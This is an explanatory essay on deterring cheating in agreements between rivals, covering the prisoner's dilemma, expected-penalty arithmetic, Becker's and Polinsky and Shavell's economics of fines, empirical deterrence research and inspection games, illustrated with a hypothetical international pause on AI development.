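# Deterring Defection: Detection, Penalties and the Enforcement of Agreements Between Rivals

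## How can the threat of a penalty keep an agreement going?

In an agreement between rivals, each side gives up something it would like to do, such as building more missiles, because the other side gives it up too. Rivals have managed this before, as Gan (2026) points out in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a paper on what a pause in AI development would need. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their strategic arms, and nearly every country joined the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that deplete the ozone layer. But each party might do better still by secretly breaking the agreement while everyone else kept it.

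Inside a country, police and courts deal with that temptation. Between states, there is usually no higher authority to make the parties keep their word, so an agreement lasts only if each party expects to lose by breaking it. Creating that expectation is deterrence. *Introduction—The Evolution of Deterrence Strategy and Research* (Freedman, 2021) defines deterrence as persuading an adversary that it would lose more than it gained from an action. Here, the action to deter is defection, also called cheating or violation, which means breaking an agreement, openly or in secret, while others keep it.

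### The prisoner's dilemma

The standard model of the temptation is a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that hoped game theory might help with nuclear strategy. The mathematician Albert Tucker named it the prisoner's dilemma and came up with its story. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, a prosecutor makes the same offer to two bank robbers held in separate cells. If only one confesses, that robber goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If neither confesses, both get token sentences on a firearms charge.

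Each robber is better off confessing, whatever the other does. But if both confess, both are worse off than if both had kept quiet.

In an agreement between two states, the states take the place of the robbers, and keeping the agreement takes the place of staying silent. Each state has four possible payoffs: T (for temptation) when it alone defects, C when both comply, D when both defect, and S (for sucker) when it alone complies. Textbooks often write R for C and P for D. Gan chose the numbers below to illustrate a deal between two countries to pause AI development. They are not estimates.

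| | The rival complies | The rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| **The party complies** | C = 2.5 | S = 0.6 |
| **The party defects** | T = 3.2 | D = 1.0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma because the payoffs are ordered T > C > D > S. The numbers represent only how one party ranks and weighs the outcomes. The two sides can have different payoffs, and the argument doesn't require comparing one side's 2.5 with the other's.

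If the two sides only promise to comply, the promise doesn't change any of the four payoffs. When the rival keeps its word, a party gets 3.2 by cheating and 2.5 by complying, a gain of 0.7 from cheating. When the rival breaks its word, the party gets 1.0 by cheating too and 0.6 by complying alone, a gain of 0.4. With these numbers, a party that trusts its rival has slightly more reason to cheat, because cheating gains more when the rival complies. Both sides can see this, so both defect, and each gets 1.0 when it could have had 2.5.

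So something has to change the payoffs. A penalty can, if the cheat has a decent chance of suffering it.

### When does cheating stop paying?

Let g be the gain from cheating, T minus C. Let p be the chance that the rival finds the violation in time for a response to take away its benefit, and let L be the loss if caught, or how much worse off a caught cheat is than an uncaught one. We can then compare the party's two options when the rival is complying.

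Complying pays C. Cheating pays T if nobody finds out in time, and T − L if somebody does. On average, then, cheating pays

(1 − p) × T + p × (T − L) = T − p × L.

Complying is at least as good when C ≥ T − p × L. Moving the terms around gives

p × L ≥ T − C, or **p × L ≥ g**.

The threat of a penalty can keep an agreement going only if it meets the deterrence condition, which requires the expected loss from getting caught cheating to be at least as large as the gain from getting away with it.

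In the example, g is 0.7. For L, Gan assumes that a country which discovers the violation in time restarts its own programme, leaving the cheating country in the same contested race as if there had been no agreement. The cheating country's payoff then falls from T to D, or from 3.2 to 1.0, so L is 2.2. The chance of timely detection must therefore be at least 0.7 / 2.2, or about 32 percent. If the chance were 20 percent, the average payoff from cheating would be 2.76, which is better than complying, but at 50 percent it would be 2.1, which is worse.

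A one-in-three chance of detection is enough to make cheating a bad bet here because the loss is about three times the gain. But a party that cheats anyway at the 32 percent threshold still has a 68 percent chance of getting away with it, as Gan notes, and an agreement about something very dangerous may need a much higher chance of detection.

The calculation also assumes that the rival is complying. If each side expects the other to cheat, both still do better by cheating, so a good inspection system makes mutual compliance possible but does not guarantee it.

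A penalty deters only if the would-be cheat believes that p and L are large. An inspectorate that would catch most violations does not deter someone who thinks it is incompetent. Mazarr (2021) argues in *Understanding Deterrence* that a potential aggressor's perceptions matter more than the real prospects, and gives the example of Japan in 1941, whose leaders convinced themselves that they could win a war against the United States.

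### Does a caught cheat keep the gain?

Writers on enforcement count the loss in two different ways, and mixing them up gives wrong answers.

In the economist Gary Becker's model of ordinary crime, from *Crime and Punishment* (1974), a person commits an offence if it promises more than the other uses of the same time and resources. Offenders keep the income from the crime whether or not they are convicted, but those convicted pay a fine, F. The loss if caught is therefore just the fine, L = F.

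Inspection games, which model an inspector with too few visits trying to catch someone who would like to break a rule, often work differently because a caught cheat loses the reward as well as paying a penalty. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) assigns zero to obeying the law, a reward r to an uncaught violation, and a penalty of b times r to a caught one, so L = g + F. A single violation is deterred if p ≥ 1 / (1 + b). If the penalty equals the reward, inspectors must catch at least half of all violations. Even in this model, someone who steals nuclear material in several small thefts keeps the rewards from the earlier ones if the inspector catches only the last.

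The running example follows the forfeiture convention. A caught cheat loses the gain of 0.7, dropping from 3.2 to the 2.5 that compliance would have yielded, and then loses another 1.5 by ending up in the race. So L = 0.7 + 1.5 = 2.2. If the cheat kept the gain and only paid a fine of 1.5, L would be 1.5 and the required chance of detection would rise from 32 percent to 47 percent.

If a cheat who is caught only has to hand back the gain, the penalty L equals the gain g, and detection has to be certain because any chance of escaping it makes cheating worthwhile. If L is smaller than g, no amount of inspection helps. A cheat who keeps a gain of 0.7 and pays a fine of 0.5 is still 0.2 ahead after being caught.

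### The levers, and the reason to join at all

The designers of an agreement can work on the deterrence condition in four ways. They can lower the gain from cheating, raise the chance of detection, speed detection up, or raise the loss. Changing one payoff at a time in the example shows how much two of these levers matter:

| Change | g | L | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 2.2 | 32% |
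| Cheating pays less (T = 2.9) | 0.4 | 1.9 | 21% |
| Complying pays more (C = 2.8) | 0.4 | 2.2 | 18% |
| A caught cheat ends with 0 | 0.7 | 3.2 | 22% |

Making compliance more attractive lowers the gain from cheating as surely as a penalty does, even though it involves no threat. Mazarr observes that the United States usually offers benefits alongside its threats when it tries to keep states from acquiring nuclear weapons.

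Inspectors also need to find violations quickly, because a late discovery may be worth nothing. *Timely inspection and deterrence*, a 2001 paper in the *European Journal of Operational Research*, models this as an inspection game with a "critical time", the longest interval within which inspectors must find a violation if the agreement is to serve its purpose. Suppose inspectors eventually uncover 60 percent of violations, but half of those too late. Then p is only 30 percent, and in the running example cheating is worthwhile. The inspectors could fix this by finding the same violations sooner.

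Catching and punishing people is expensive, which is a reason not to make enforcement as strict as possible. Becker points out that a government that cared only about deterrence could have almost as little crime as it liked by pushing the chance of conviction close to 1 and setting punishments above the gain from the crime. The expense is a bigger obstacle for treaties, because the parties who bear it can refuse to sign.

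The participation condition requires that joining the agreement, with its inspections and its risk of wrongful penalties, be better for each party than staying out. In the example, mutual compliance is worth 2.5 to a party and staying out means the race, which is worth 1.0, so a party will join only if inspections and false alarms reduce the value of joining by at most 1.5. Suppose inspections reduce it by 0.5, and there is a one-in-ten chance that a false alarm (a finding of violation against a party that complied) tips everyone back into the race. The risk of a false alarm reduces it by another 0.15 on average, so joining is worth 1.85 and the party signs. If inspections reduce it by 1.4 instead, joining is worth 0.95 and the party stays out, even if those inspections would have caught every violation.

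False alarms also weaken deterrence. A party that may be penalized even if it complies has less reason to comply. In the example, a false alarm rate of one in ten raises the required chance of detection from 32 to about 39 percent.

Staying out may also be preferable to racing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an "optional" prisoner's dilemma, in which a player can decline to play and receive a payoff between those for mutual defection and mutual cooperation. A sensible player then takes part only if it expects the other to cooperate. Inspections and penalties therefore give a country a reason to sign, even though they constrain it, because they give it grounds to believe that its rival will comply.

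### Punishing a violation and making it fail

Strategists distinguish two ways to discourage an action. Deterrence by punishment threatens a penalty afterwards, such as economic sanctions. Deterrence by denial makes the action unlikely to succeed, for instance by stationing enough troops on a border to defeat an invasion. Freedman traces the distinction to the strategist Glenn Snyder's 1961 work.

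Most of the classic studies, according to Mazarr, judge denial more reliable than punishment. An invader can see the troops in its path. A threat to punish depends on the defender's willingness to carry it out later, when doing so may be dangerous, and an aggressor can always hope that the defender will lose its nerve. Freedman adds that punishment requires knowing who the attacker is, whereas resilience and protection can frustrate an unidentified attacker. This difference matters a good deal when violations are secret.

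A defence prepared in advance lowers g in the deterrence condition, because a violation that will probably fail is worth less to attempt. A fine raises L. A timely response to a discovered violation can do some of both. In the running example, when the other country restarts its programme, it takes away the cheat's head start, worth 0.7 (denial), and ends the cooperation the cheat was enjoying, worth another 1.5 (punishment).

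Denial alone does not always deter cheating. If a party that tries to cheat and fails ends up as well off as if it had complied, it will try whenever it has some chance of success. To deter it, either failure must be certain or the attempt must carry a penalty. That penalty could be a sanction or, between parties who deal with each other repeatedly, the loss of future cooperation.

### Why rivals in AI face this problem

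Governments that might slow development of the most capable AI systems worry that a foreign competitor would carry on and overtake them. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes the view behind this worry as a prisoner's dilemma. On that view, whoever first builds artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain, could gain enough power to dominate everyone else, so each side does best to race whatever the other does. The paper argues that these payoffs are wrong. A race raises the risk of catastrophe for the winner too, which lowers D, the payoff when both sides race, and being first may not bring domination, which lowers T, the payoff for racing while the other side holds back. In the revised ranking, T is no higher than C, the payoff when both hold back, so a country that trusts its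 rival gains nothing by cheating, though it would still hate to be the only one holding back. If this is right, an AI agreement depends more on reassurance than on penalties. But governments act on the payoffs they believe in, and one that expects the winner to take everything will see a large gain from cheating and doubt that anyone could punish a rival that had already won.

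## Can a larger penalty make up for a smaller chance of being caught?

The deterrence condition multiplies the chance of detection by the loss if caught, so in theory an increase in one can make up for a decrease in the other. If inspectors catch half as many cheats, doubling the loss leaves the product unchanged. If this worked in practice, rivals could agree to a severe penalty and let in very few inspectors.

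The idea comes from the economics of crime. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) traces the subject back to Montesquieu, the Italian philosopher Cesare Beccaria and especially the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who in 1789 gave a rule for how large a fine should be when some offenders escape. Economists then mostly ignored the subject until Becker's 1968 article. Because looking for offenders costs money, Becker also asked how hard the authorities should look, a question Bentham had not asked.

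### Becker's trade

A government that wants to catch more offenders has to pay for more police, courts and equipment. Becker points out that a fine costs society almost nothing apart from the expense of collecting it, because the money the offender loses goes to somebody else. So the cheapest way to achieve a given level of deterrence would seem to be catching few offenders and fining them heavily.

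Suppose a violation gains the offender 10 and, as in Becker's model, an offender who is caught loses only the fine, F. If the chance of being caught is p, the fine deters when p × F ≥ 10. The table compares three policies for which p × F is exactly 10. The last column is calculated for 1,000 parties, assuming that checking a party always reveals any violation.

| Chance of detection | Fine | Expected fine | Checks needed |
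|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 10 | 500 |
| 0.2 | 50 | 10 | 200 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 10 | 10 |

All three policies are equally discouraging to risk-neutral parties, meaning those who care only about the average result. But a fine of 1,000 needs only 10 checks, while a fine of 20 needs 500. The same reasoning applies below 1 percent. Becker concludes that if offenders are risk-neutral, enforcement costs least when the chance of conviction is arbitrarily close to zero and the punishment is raised to match.

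He suspects that governments have made this trade before. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, English-speaking countries caught relatively few offenders and punished them severely. More police meant more public spending, while harsher sentences for the few people convicted had no obvious cost.

Bentham's rule sets the fine at the harm divided by the chance of detection. If a violation does harm worth 10 and half of the offenders escape, the fine is 20, and an offender expects to pay for the harm done. People then offend only when they gain more than others lose. Under this theory, a firm that saves 15 by releasing a pollutant that does damage worth 10 should release it and risk the fine. Polinsky and Shavell show that it is best to tolerate even some offences that do slightly more harm than good, because preventing them would cost more than it is worth.

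Rivals who have agreed to limit a weapon usually want no violations at all, so the expected penalty has to match what the cheat gains, whatever the harm to everyone else. Even for ordinary crime, Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, doubts that society puts any positive value on what a murderer or an arsonist gains from the crime.

### What the cheat has to lose

A fine of 1,000 deters someone who owns 50 no more than a fine of 50 would, because nobody can collect more than 50. If the gain from cheating is 10, the deterrence condition becomes p × 50 ≥ 10, so the chance of detection, p, must be at least 20 percent. With a 10 percent chance of detection, the expected loss would be at most 5, half the gain, however large the fine. If the authorities can also confiscate the gain, the cheat stands to lose 60, and the minimum chance of detection drops to about 17 percent.

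Polinsky and Shavell use the limit on what offenders can pay to explain why societies fund prisons. American police make an arrest for only about 14 percent of burglaries, so a fine would have to be at least seven times the value of the stolen goods to make burglary unprofitable on average. Few burglars could pay that. Almost half of the inmates in American jails reported an income below $600 in the month before their latest arrest. Prison can punish people who have no money, but it is much more expensive than a fine, since society pays for guards and buildings and nobody receives what the prisoner loses.

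### A reason to stop at the lesser offence

Stigler agrees that harsher punishment seems to add deterrence at almost no expense, since seizing everything an offender owns may cost little more than collecting a moderate fine. But he objects that offenders also choose how much harm to do. A thief who will lose a hand for taking five dollars may as well take five thousand. If minor assault carries the death penalty, the law gives an attacker no reason to stop short of murder.

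Economists call this reason to stop at a smaller violation "marginal deterrence." Suppose that a party could gain 11 from a small violation or 14 from a large one, and that either carries the maximum fine of 50 with a 20 percent chance of detection. The expected fine is 10 for both, so the party comes out 1 ahead from the small violation and 4 ahead from the large one, and it commits the large one. If the fine for the small violation is cut to 30, its expected fine falls to 6. The party then comes out 5 ahead from the small violation and chooses that one instead.

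With the lower fine, however, a different party that gains only 8 from the small violation will now cheat, but it would have complied when the expected fine was 10. Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge this conflict, and there is no general way around it. A schedule of penalties that rises steeply enough to restrain the worst offenders may set the penalties for small violations too low to keep others from offending at all.

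They give a second reason to keep penalties for small offences below the maximum, which is that the same patrol can detect many kinds of offence. One officer at the roadside can spot litterers, speeders and drivers who run red lights. If the state needs a 20 percent chance of detection to deter the most serious offence, it gets the same chance for minor ones at no extra cost. A fine of 10 is then enough to deter a minor offence with a gain of 2. Raising that fine to 50 would save money only if the state cut patrols, which would leave the serious offence undeterred.

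### Attitudes to risk

A 1 percent chance of losing 1,000 and a 50 percent chance of losing 20 both carry an average loss of 10, but most people would not regard them as equivalent. A risk-averse person, who would pay to avoid a gamble, finds the small chance of ruin worse. For someone who owns 1,000 and whose satisfaction rises with the square root of wealth, the expected loss of satisfaction is 0.01 × √1,000, or about 0.32, under the heavy fine, and 0.5 × (√1,000 − √980), or about 0.16, under the light one. The rare, heavy fine therefore deters this person about twice as well as the frequent, light one.

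Becker's trade of a larger fine for a lower chance of detection exposes people who offend anyway, or whom a court convicts by mistake, to a much larger risk. Polinsky and Shavell count that risk as a loss to society. They conclude that the best fine for risk-averse people is generally below the maximum, combined with a higher chance of detection.

Someone who likes risk instead fears a likely small penalty more than an unlikely large one. Judges had long reported that offenders care more about the chance of conviction than about the sentence. In Becker's model, this is true only if offenders prefer risk, at least within the range of punishments they face.

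For prison, a more ordinary explanation is that a ten-year sentence may feel less than ten times as bad as a one-year sentence. Polinsky and Shavell observe that much of the stigma may come from having been in jail at all, and that people give little weight to years that lie far ahead. If ten years feels three times as bad as one, a government that replaces a one-year sentence with a ten-year sentence can cut the chance of conviction only to a third of its former level, not a tenth, without weakening deterrence. The condition p × L ≥ g still holds if L measures the loss as the offender sees it, but L grows much more slowly than the sentence.

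### Mistakes and the cost of punishing

Investigators sometimes clear the guilty and condemn the innocent. Among the parties they examine, let a be the chance that they clear one that cheated, and w the chance that they condemn one that complied. A cheat expects to pay p × (1 − a) × F, and a complying party expects to pay p × w × F. Only the difference gives a reason to comply:

(1 − a − w) × p × F.

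Clearing a violator and punishing an innocent party weaken deterrence equally. If each mistake happens in a tenth of examinations, a fine of 20 with a 50 percent chance of examination gives an incentive to comply of only 8, which is too little to deter a violation worth 10. Raising the fine to 25 brings the incentive up to 10. If the violator owns only 50, the fine cannot exceed that amount, and the mistakes raise the minimum chance of examination needed for deterrence from 20 to 25 percent.

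With the same error rates, the policy of rare, heavy fines requires a fine of 1,250. A complying party then faces a one-in-a-thousand chance of wrongly losing 1,250, compared with a one-in-twenty chance of wrongly losing 25. The average loss is 1.25 in both cases, but a risk-averse party minds the rarer, larger loss much more, and it can refuse to join a voluntary agreement. Within a country, Polinsky and Shavell argue that concern about fining innocent people may justify a substantially lower fine, because people who obey the law often far outnumber those who don't.

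Imposing a penalty also costs money each time. Polinsky and Shavell (1990), in *Enforcement Costs and the Optimal Magnitude and Probability of Fines*, add that cost to Bentham's rule. If a polluter does $10,000 of harm, the authorities catch half of all polluters, and each fine costs $3,000 to impose, the right fine is $23,000. This is the harm divided by the chance of being caught ($20,000), plus the cost of imposing the fine ($3,000).

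That adjustment makes the fine larger, but their extensions of the model weaken the case for heavy penalties. People facing a large fine resist it harder and hide their assets, so the cost of collecting it rises with its size. They also try harder to avoid being caught. If raising the fine from 20 to 50 leads cheats to hide so well that the chance of detection drops from 50 to 20 percent, the expected fine is still 10. Becker also raises the possibility that judges and juries may refuse to convict when they find the punishment excessive. In both cases p falls because L rose, whereas the simple arithmetic assumes that one can change without affecting the other. The chance of detection would also fall if inspectors relaxed because heavy penalties had made cheating rare.

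### Tax evasion and the meaning of detection

Governments have not raised penalties nearly as far as Becker's argument allows. In 1995, American tax authorities audited 1.7 percent of individual returns, and the usual civil penalty was 20 percent of the underpayment. Polinsky and Shavell calculate that someone who evaded a dollar of tax would, on average, pay back about two cents. One would expect a great deal of evasion at that rate, and Polinsky and Shavell suggest that governments should probably punish more heavily in many areas.

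But the audit rate may be a poor measure of the chance of detection. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat*, studied more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The authorities thoroughly audited half of them, chosen at random. The audits found almost no evasion on income that someone else, such as an employer, also reported, but substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayers reported.

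The difference probably has little to do with penalties. When there is a second report, a tax office can find a discrepancy without auditing anyone, so it is very likely to detect a false return. Without one, it has to search for false returns. People were not randomly assigned a type of income, and the self-employed may differ from employees in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of detection. Still, the gap is large and in the direction the deterrence condition predicts. It also suggests that obtaining records the potential cheat does not control is a cheaper way to raise p than sending more inspectors.

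### Certainty against severity

Beccaria, whom economists count among the founders of their theory, would not have liked Becker's trade of a smaller chance of being caught for a larger penalty. He wrote that "the certainty of punishment even if moderate will always make a stronger impression," a line the criminologist Daniel Nagin quotes in *Deterrence*. Nagin's review of modern research largely agrees with Beccaria, but attributes the deterrent effect specifically to the certainty of being caught. There is far less evidence that more severe punishment deters.

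Early evidence on this was weak. Becker cited studies from the 1960s that compared American states and found that crime usually responded more to the chance of punishment than to its severity. Nagin faults such comparisons because crime rates affect punishment as well as the other way round, and because prison reduces crime by locking offenders up, even if it deters nobody.

Nagin judges five later studies to be better. Two of them looked at whether young Americans offend less once they reach the age at which adult courts take over and penalties rise sharply. In Florida, arrest histories showed only a tiny drop in offending at 18, not statistically distinguishable from zero. In a national survey, young men did notice the change, and on average put their chance of going to jail for car theft 5.2 percentage points higher once they reached their state's age of majority. But the survey provided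 no convincing evidence that they committed fewer crimes.

Longer sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, also had no apparent effect on killings when researchers compared the city with others that had followed similar trends. California's "three strikes" law, which threatened people who had two serious convictions with at least 25 years in prison for a third, did have an effect. Their arrest rates were about 20 percent lower than those of similar offenders who had been tried for a second serious crime but convicted of a lesser one. The added prison time probably cost far more than the avoided crimes would have.

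The fifth study was a randomized trial on people who had not paid their court fines. The imminent threat of a short stay in jail got many of them to pay, an effect known as "the miracle of the cells". The certainty of being caught deters nobody unless something unpleasant follows, but apparently the punishment need not be very large. Nagin thinks the first bit of punishment provides most of the deterrence, and that adding years to an already long sentence provides little or no more.

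The evidence that catching people matters comes mostly from policing:

- In September 1944, German occupiers arrested the entire Danish police force. Robberies rose sharply, while fraud, which depends less on visible policing, changed less.
- In Washington, D.C., terror alerts in 2002 and 2003 put more officers around the National Mall, by some accounts 50 percent more. Crime fell significantly on those days.
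- In Minneapolis, researchers randomly chose some high-crime locations and roughly doubled police patrols there. Calls about crime fell by between 6 and 13 percent compared with the other locations.

The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary of Nagin's earlier work for American policymakers, calls the certainty of being caught "vastly more powerful" than the punishment. That claim is stronger than these studies support. A test of Becker's trade must hold p × F constant while changing the mix, and none of them did so. They show that adding police usually reduces crime and that adding years to long sentences mostly does not.

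They also do not show that detecting a crime afterwards deters much. Nagin found no good evidence that faster police responses or better investigations improve the chance of an arrest by much. He thinks most of the benefit comes from officers who act as sentinels, whose presence persuades people not to try. An officer at the door makes a burglary less likely to succeed and an arrest more likely. This is partly what the previous section called denial, and a heavy penalty cannot substitute for it.

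Nagin also suggests why detection could matter more than the official penalty even to a perfectly calculating offender. A person can lose friends, family and a job just by being arrested. Suppose an offender's loss from disgrace is 30 and the fine is 10, so that L is 40. Doubling the chance of detection would double the expected loss, while doubling the fine would raise it by only a quarter.

### When a fine makes things worse

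A penalty can sometimes increase the behaviour it is meant to stop. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) followed ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. Parents were supposed to collect their children by four o'clock, but some came late. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres announced a fine of 10 shekels per child, under three dollars, for parents more than ten minutes late, while the other four made no change.

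The six centres averaged 8 late pick-ups a week each before the fine and 16 during it. When the fine ended in the seventeenth week, late pick-ups did not go back down, and they averaged 19 in the last four weeks. At the other centres, the average drifted from 10 to about 8.

Teachers always knew who was late, so detection was certain throughout. Only the penalty changed, and Gneezy and Rustichini argue that parents came to see it as smaller than before. The contract had not specified a penalty for lateness, so parents might have worried that the centre would eventually do something drastic, such as expel the child. From the fine, they learned that the worst that could happen was a charge of 10 shekels, less than a babysitter earned in an hour, and they still knew this after the fine was removed. On this account, the parents acted much as the deterrence condition predicts, because their estimate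 of L had dropped.

*A Fine Is a Price* does not claim that fines usually backfire, and it accepts that a very large one would probably have stopped the lateness. The effect may also be fragile. In *Is a Fine Still a Price* (Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, 2020), fines deterred people who were surveyed about the same situation, and their answers returned to where they had started once the fines were gone. The survey does not overturn the field result, because saying what you would do is easier than getting to day care on time, but it makes generalising from ten day-care centres unwise. The narrower lesson is that a small, fixed penalty can deter less than a vague threat if people had imagined something more serious.

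### Seeing the penalty but not the monitoring

In most of the calculations above, the offender knows both p and F. In practice, people can usually look up the penalty but can only guess at how closely anyone is watching. They might take a harsh penalty as a sign that the authorities care a lot and are watching closely. Or they might reason like Becker and suspect that the penalty is harsh to make up for a lack of police.

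Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026), in *Opening the Black Box*, tested this in a pre-registered online experiment with 675 participants, who played once in groups of three. One player could take 1,500 points that would otherwise go to the German Red Cross. If caught, this player returned the points and paid a sanction of 100, 700, 1,300 or 1,900 points. Another player chose the chance of detection, from 25 to 85 percent, and a higher chance cost more. The first player saw the sanction but not the chance of detection, and could earn money by guessing it correctly.

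A taker who is caught forfeits the gain of 1,500, so L is 1,500 plus the sanction. The sanction of 100 would deter a selfish, risk-neutral player only if the chance of detection were at least 94 percent, which the game did not allow. With a sanction of 1,900, a 44 percent chance would be enough.

In the two versions of the game where a player chose the sanction, enforcers monitored more heavily when the sanction was higher. In a third version, where a computer drew the sanction at random, this link disappeared. The takers did not notice these patterns. On average, they estimated about the same chance of detection at every sanction, though 34 percent expected more monitoring with higher sanctions and 33 percent expected less.

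Higher sanctions still reduced taking, but they did so by increasing the known part of the expected loss, not by leading players to believe that enforcement was tighter. Even under the lowest sanction, where taking was profitable at every available chance of detection, the estimates from Friehe and colleagues imply that at least a quarter of the players left the money to the charity. Some people comply because they think cheating is wrong, which a model built only from p, L and g does not account for.

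An enforcer who improves monitoring without announcing it may therefore gain little deterrence. If the enforcer announces a bigger fine instead, people still won't know that inspectors have become harder to fool.

### From people to firms and states

Becker's idea of making up for a smaller chance of being caught with a larger penalty suits firms better than burglars, because firms generally have more to lose. Polinsky and Shavell note that American fines for breaches of health and safety rules are often tiny compared with a company's assets. One estimate put the average monetary penalty on corporate offenders at 33 percent of the harm they caused, although it left out restitution, civil penalties and private lawsuits. So there is room to raise fines before they exceed what a company can pay.

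A firm can't pay more than it has, which limits deterrence when the possible harm exceeds its assets, as it might for a chemical plant or an AI company. One remedy is to penalize the dangerous act before any harm occurs. In an example from Polinsky and Shavell, a firm stores chemicals in a substandard tank that has a 10 percent chance of rupturing and causing $10 million of damage. If the state waits for the rupture, it needs a penalty of $10 million, which the firm may not have, whereas a penalty for using the tank need only be $1 million.

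The limit on penalties for states is different, and depends on how much harm the other parties can do to them. In the running example of a pause in AI development, deterrence required a 22 percent chance of timely detection even if a caught cheat was left with nothing. If the other parties can't do anything worse than that, writing a harsher penalty into the treaty makes no difference.

Becker could treat fines as nearly free because somebody receives the money, but that saving also largely disappears with an embargo. An embargo is more like imprisonment, which costs the punisher as well as the punished. The countries that stop trading with the one that cheated lose income too, and they may not be willing to go through with it.

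The idea of marginal deterrence applies fairly well to agreements between rivals. If the parties respond to every breach by abandoning the agreement, a government that has gone slightly over a limit has little reason to stop there. Smaller penalties for smaller breaches would give it a reason not to go further.

It is less clear how the evidence on certainty and severity applies to governments. Unlike a teenager deciding whether to steal a car, a government has intelligence agencies to estimate how likely it is to get caught. But governments have much less experience to learn from. In a city with thousands of burglars, even a 1 percent chance of arrest leads to regular convictions, so everyone can see that the penalty is real. If a treaty has only a few parties and one of them cheats each year, with a 1 percent chance of detection, it would take a hundred years on average to catch the first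 cheat.

A long-running violation gives inspectors more than one chance to detect it. Stigler notes that if each offence has a chance p of detection, the chance of detection at least once in n offences is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A secret programme with a 1 percent chance of discovery each month has a 45 percent chance of discovery within five years, which helps only if five years is soon enough. Stigler adds that a clever offender will therefore make rare attempts at very large prizes.

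Ordinary crime and violations of agreements between states differ most in what happens when deterrence fails. A government can tolerate some burglary, and under the theory of optimal fines it should. Deterrence can also fail between states, because leaders may misjudge the odds or care less about the penalty than the others assumed. If inspectors catch half of all violations in time, the other parties still have an even chance of stopping one that occurs. If inspectors catch only 1 percent and the penalty is fifty times larger, a cheat faces the same expected penalty, but 99 out of 100 violations go ahead.

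## What changes when the inspector also chooses how hard to look?

Inspectors have budgets and other work to do, so a government or treaty can't simply set the chance of detection, as the examples so far have assumed. If heavy penalties make cheating rare, inspectors have little to catch and may not look as hard. A would-be cheat who expects this has less to fear than the size of the penalty suggests.

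### Solving the inspection game

In the simplest inspection game, a party decides whether to violate a rule while an inspector decides whether to check, and neither sees the other's choice first. A violation gains the party g if the inspector doesn't check. If the inspector does check, the violation always comes to light, and the party loses F. The inspector pays k for each inspection and earns b for each catch. With g = 4, F = 6, k = 1 and b = 5, the payoffs are as follows, with the party's first:

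| | Inspector checks | Inspector doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| **Party violates** | −6, 4 | 4, 0 |
| **Party complies** | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the inspector always checks, the party complies, so the inspector is wasting money and stops checking. The party then violates, and the inspector starts checking again. In the game's only equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, both choose at random.

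Each player's probability must leave the other indifferent. If the party violates with probability v, an inspection earns v × b on average and costs k, so the inspector is indifferent when v = k/b = 1/5, or 20 percent. If the inspector checks with probability p, a violation is worth (1 − p) × g − p × F to the party on average. The party is indifferent when this is zero, which happens at p = g/(g + F) = 4/10, or 40 percent.

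A caught cheat forfeits the gain, so L = g + F = 10. At the inspector's rate of 40 percent, p × L = g, so cheating exactly breaks even.

If F rises from 6 to 16, the inspection rate halves to 4/20, or 20 percent. The violation rate stays at 20 percent because F doesn't appear in k/b, so the heavier penalty deters no additional violations. Since the inspector now misses four violations in five instead of three in five, the share of occasions on which a party cheats undetected rises from 12 to 16 percent.

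### Tsebelis's challenge to Becker

This result comes from the political scientist George Tsebelis. In *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis* (1989), he accused Becker and other economists of treating the police like the weather. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella can take the chance of rain as given, because the decision doesn't affect the rain. A driver deciding whether to speed can't take the chance of being caught as given, because the police respond to how many people are speeding. Tsebelis named the mistake the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy", after the castaway who planned as if he were alone until he found a footprint.

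Tsebelis accepts that a higher penalty may well reduce violations at first. But the police then notice that they are catching fewer people and cut their patrols, and violations climb back to where they were. Rewards for obeying the law have no lasting effect either because, like penalties, they change only the public's payoffs. To reduce violations, one has to change the inspector's payoffs. If inspections cost 0.5 instead of 1 in the example, violations fall to 10 percent.

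Tsebelis applies the same reasoning to economic sanctions. A country breaks a rule every time if it would lose less from sanctions than it gains from the violation. If it would lose more, the game has only the random equilibrium, and making the sanctions even harsher does not change how often the country breaks the rule. He thinks this could explain why scholars find that sanctions have so little effect.

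His evidence was indirect. A 1978 review by Nagin had found no reliable proof that penalties deter crime, as one would expect if inspectors always adjusted how hard they looked. But this finding could also be because offenders ignore the later years of a long sentence.

### Does anyone really play this way?

One objection is that the players have no reason to randomize as the equilibrium prescribes. When the inspector checks 40 percent of the time, the party does equally well by violating, complying or choosing between the two at random, whatever the odds. Chiarini and Marzano (2016), in *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?*, point out that each player would be randomizing only to keep the other in equilibrium, and ask why anyone would want to do that.

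The economist John Harsanyi had given an answer in 1973. Real players know small things about their own situation that their opponents don't. A tax office may be short of staff this month, or a taxpayer may be unusually confident of winning an appeal. Each then has a definite reason to act one way or the other, but to an outsider the choices look random, with nearly the same frequencies as in the equilibrium. This makes the equilibrium more believable without changing Tsebelis's result.

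Chiarini and Marzano object more convincingly that the two players' payoffs are often linked. A tax office collects the fines that evaders pay, so a higher fine gives it more reason to audit. Suppose the inspector in the example receives both the gain g that a caught violator forfeits and the penalty F, so that b = g + F. Violations then occur with probability k/(g + F), which is 10 percent when F is 6 and 5 percent when F is 16. Raising the penalty now reduces violations because it also changes the inspector's payoffs.

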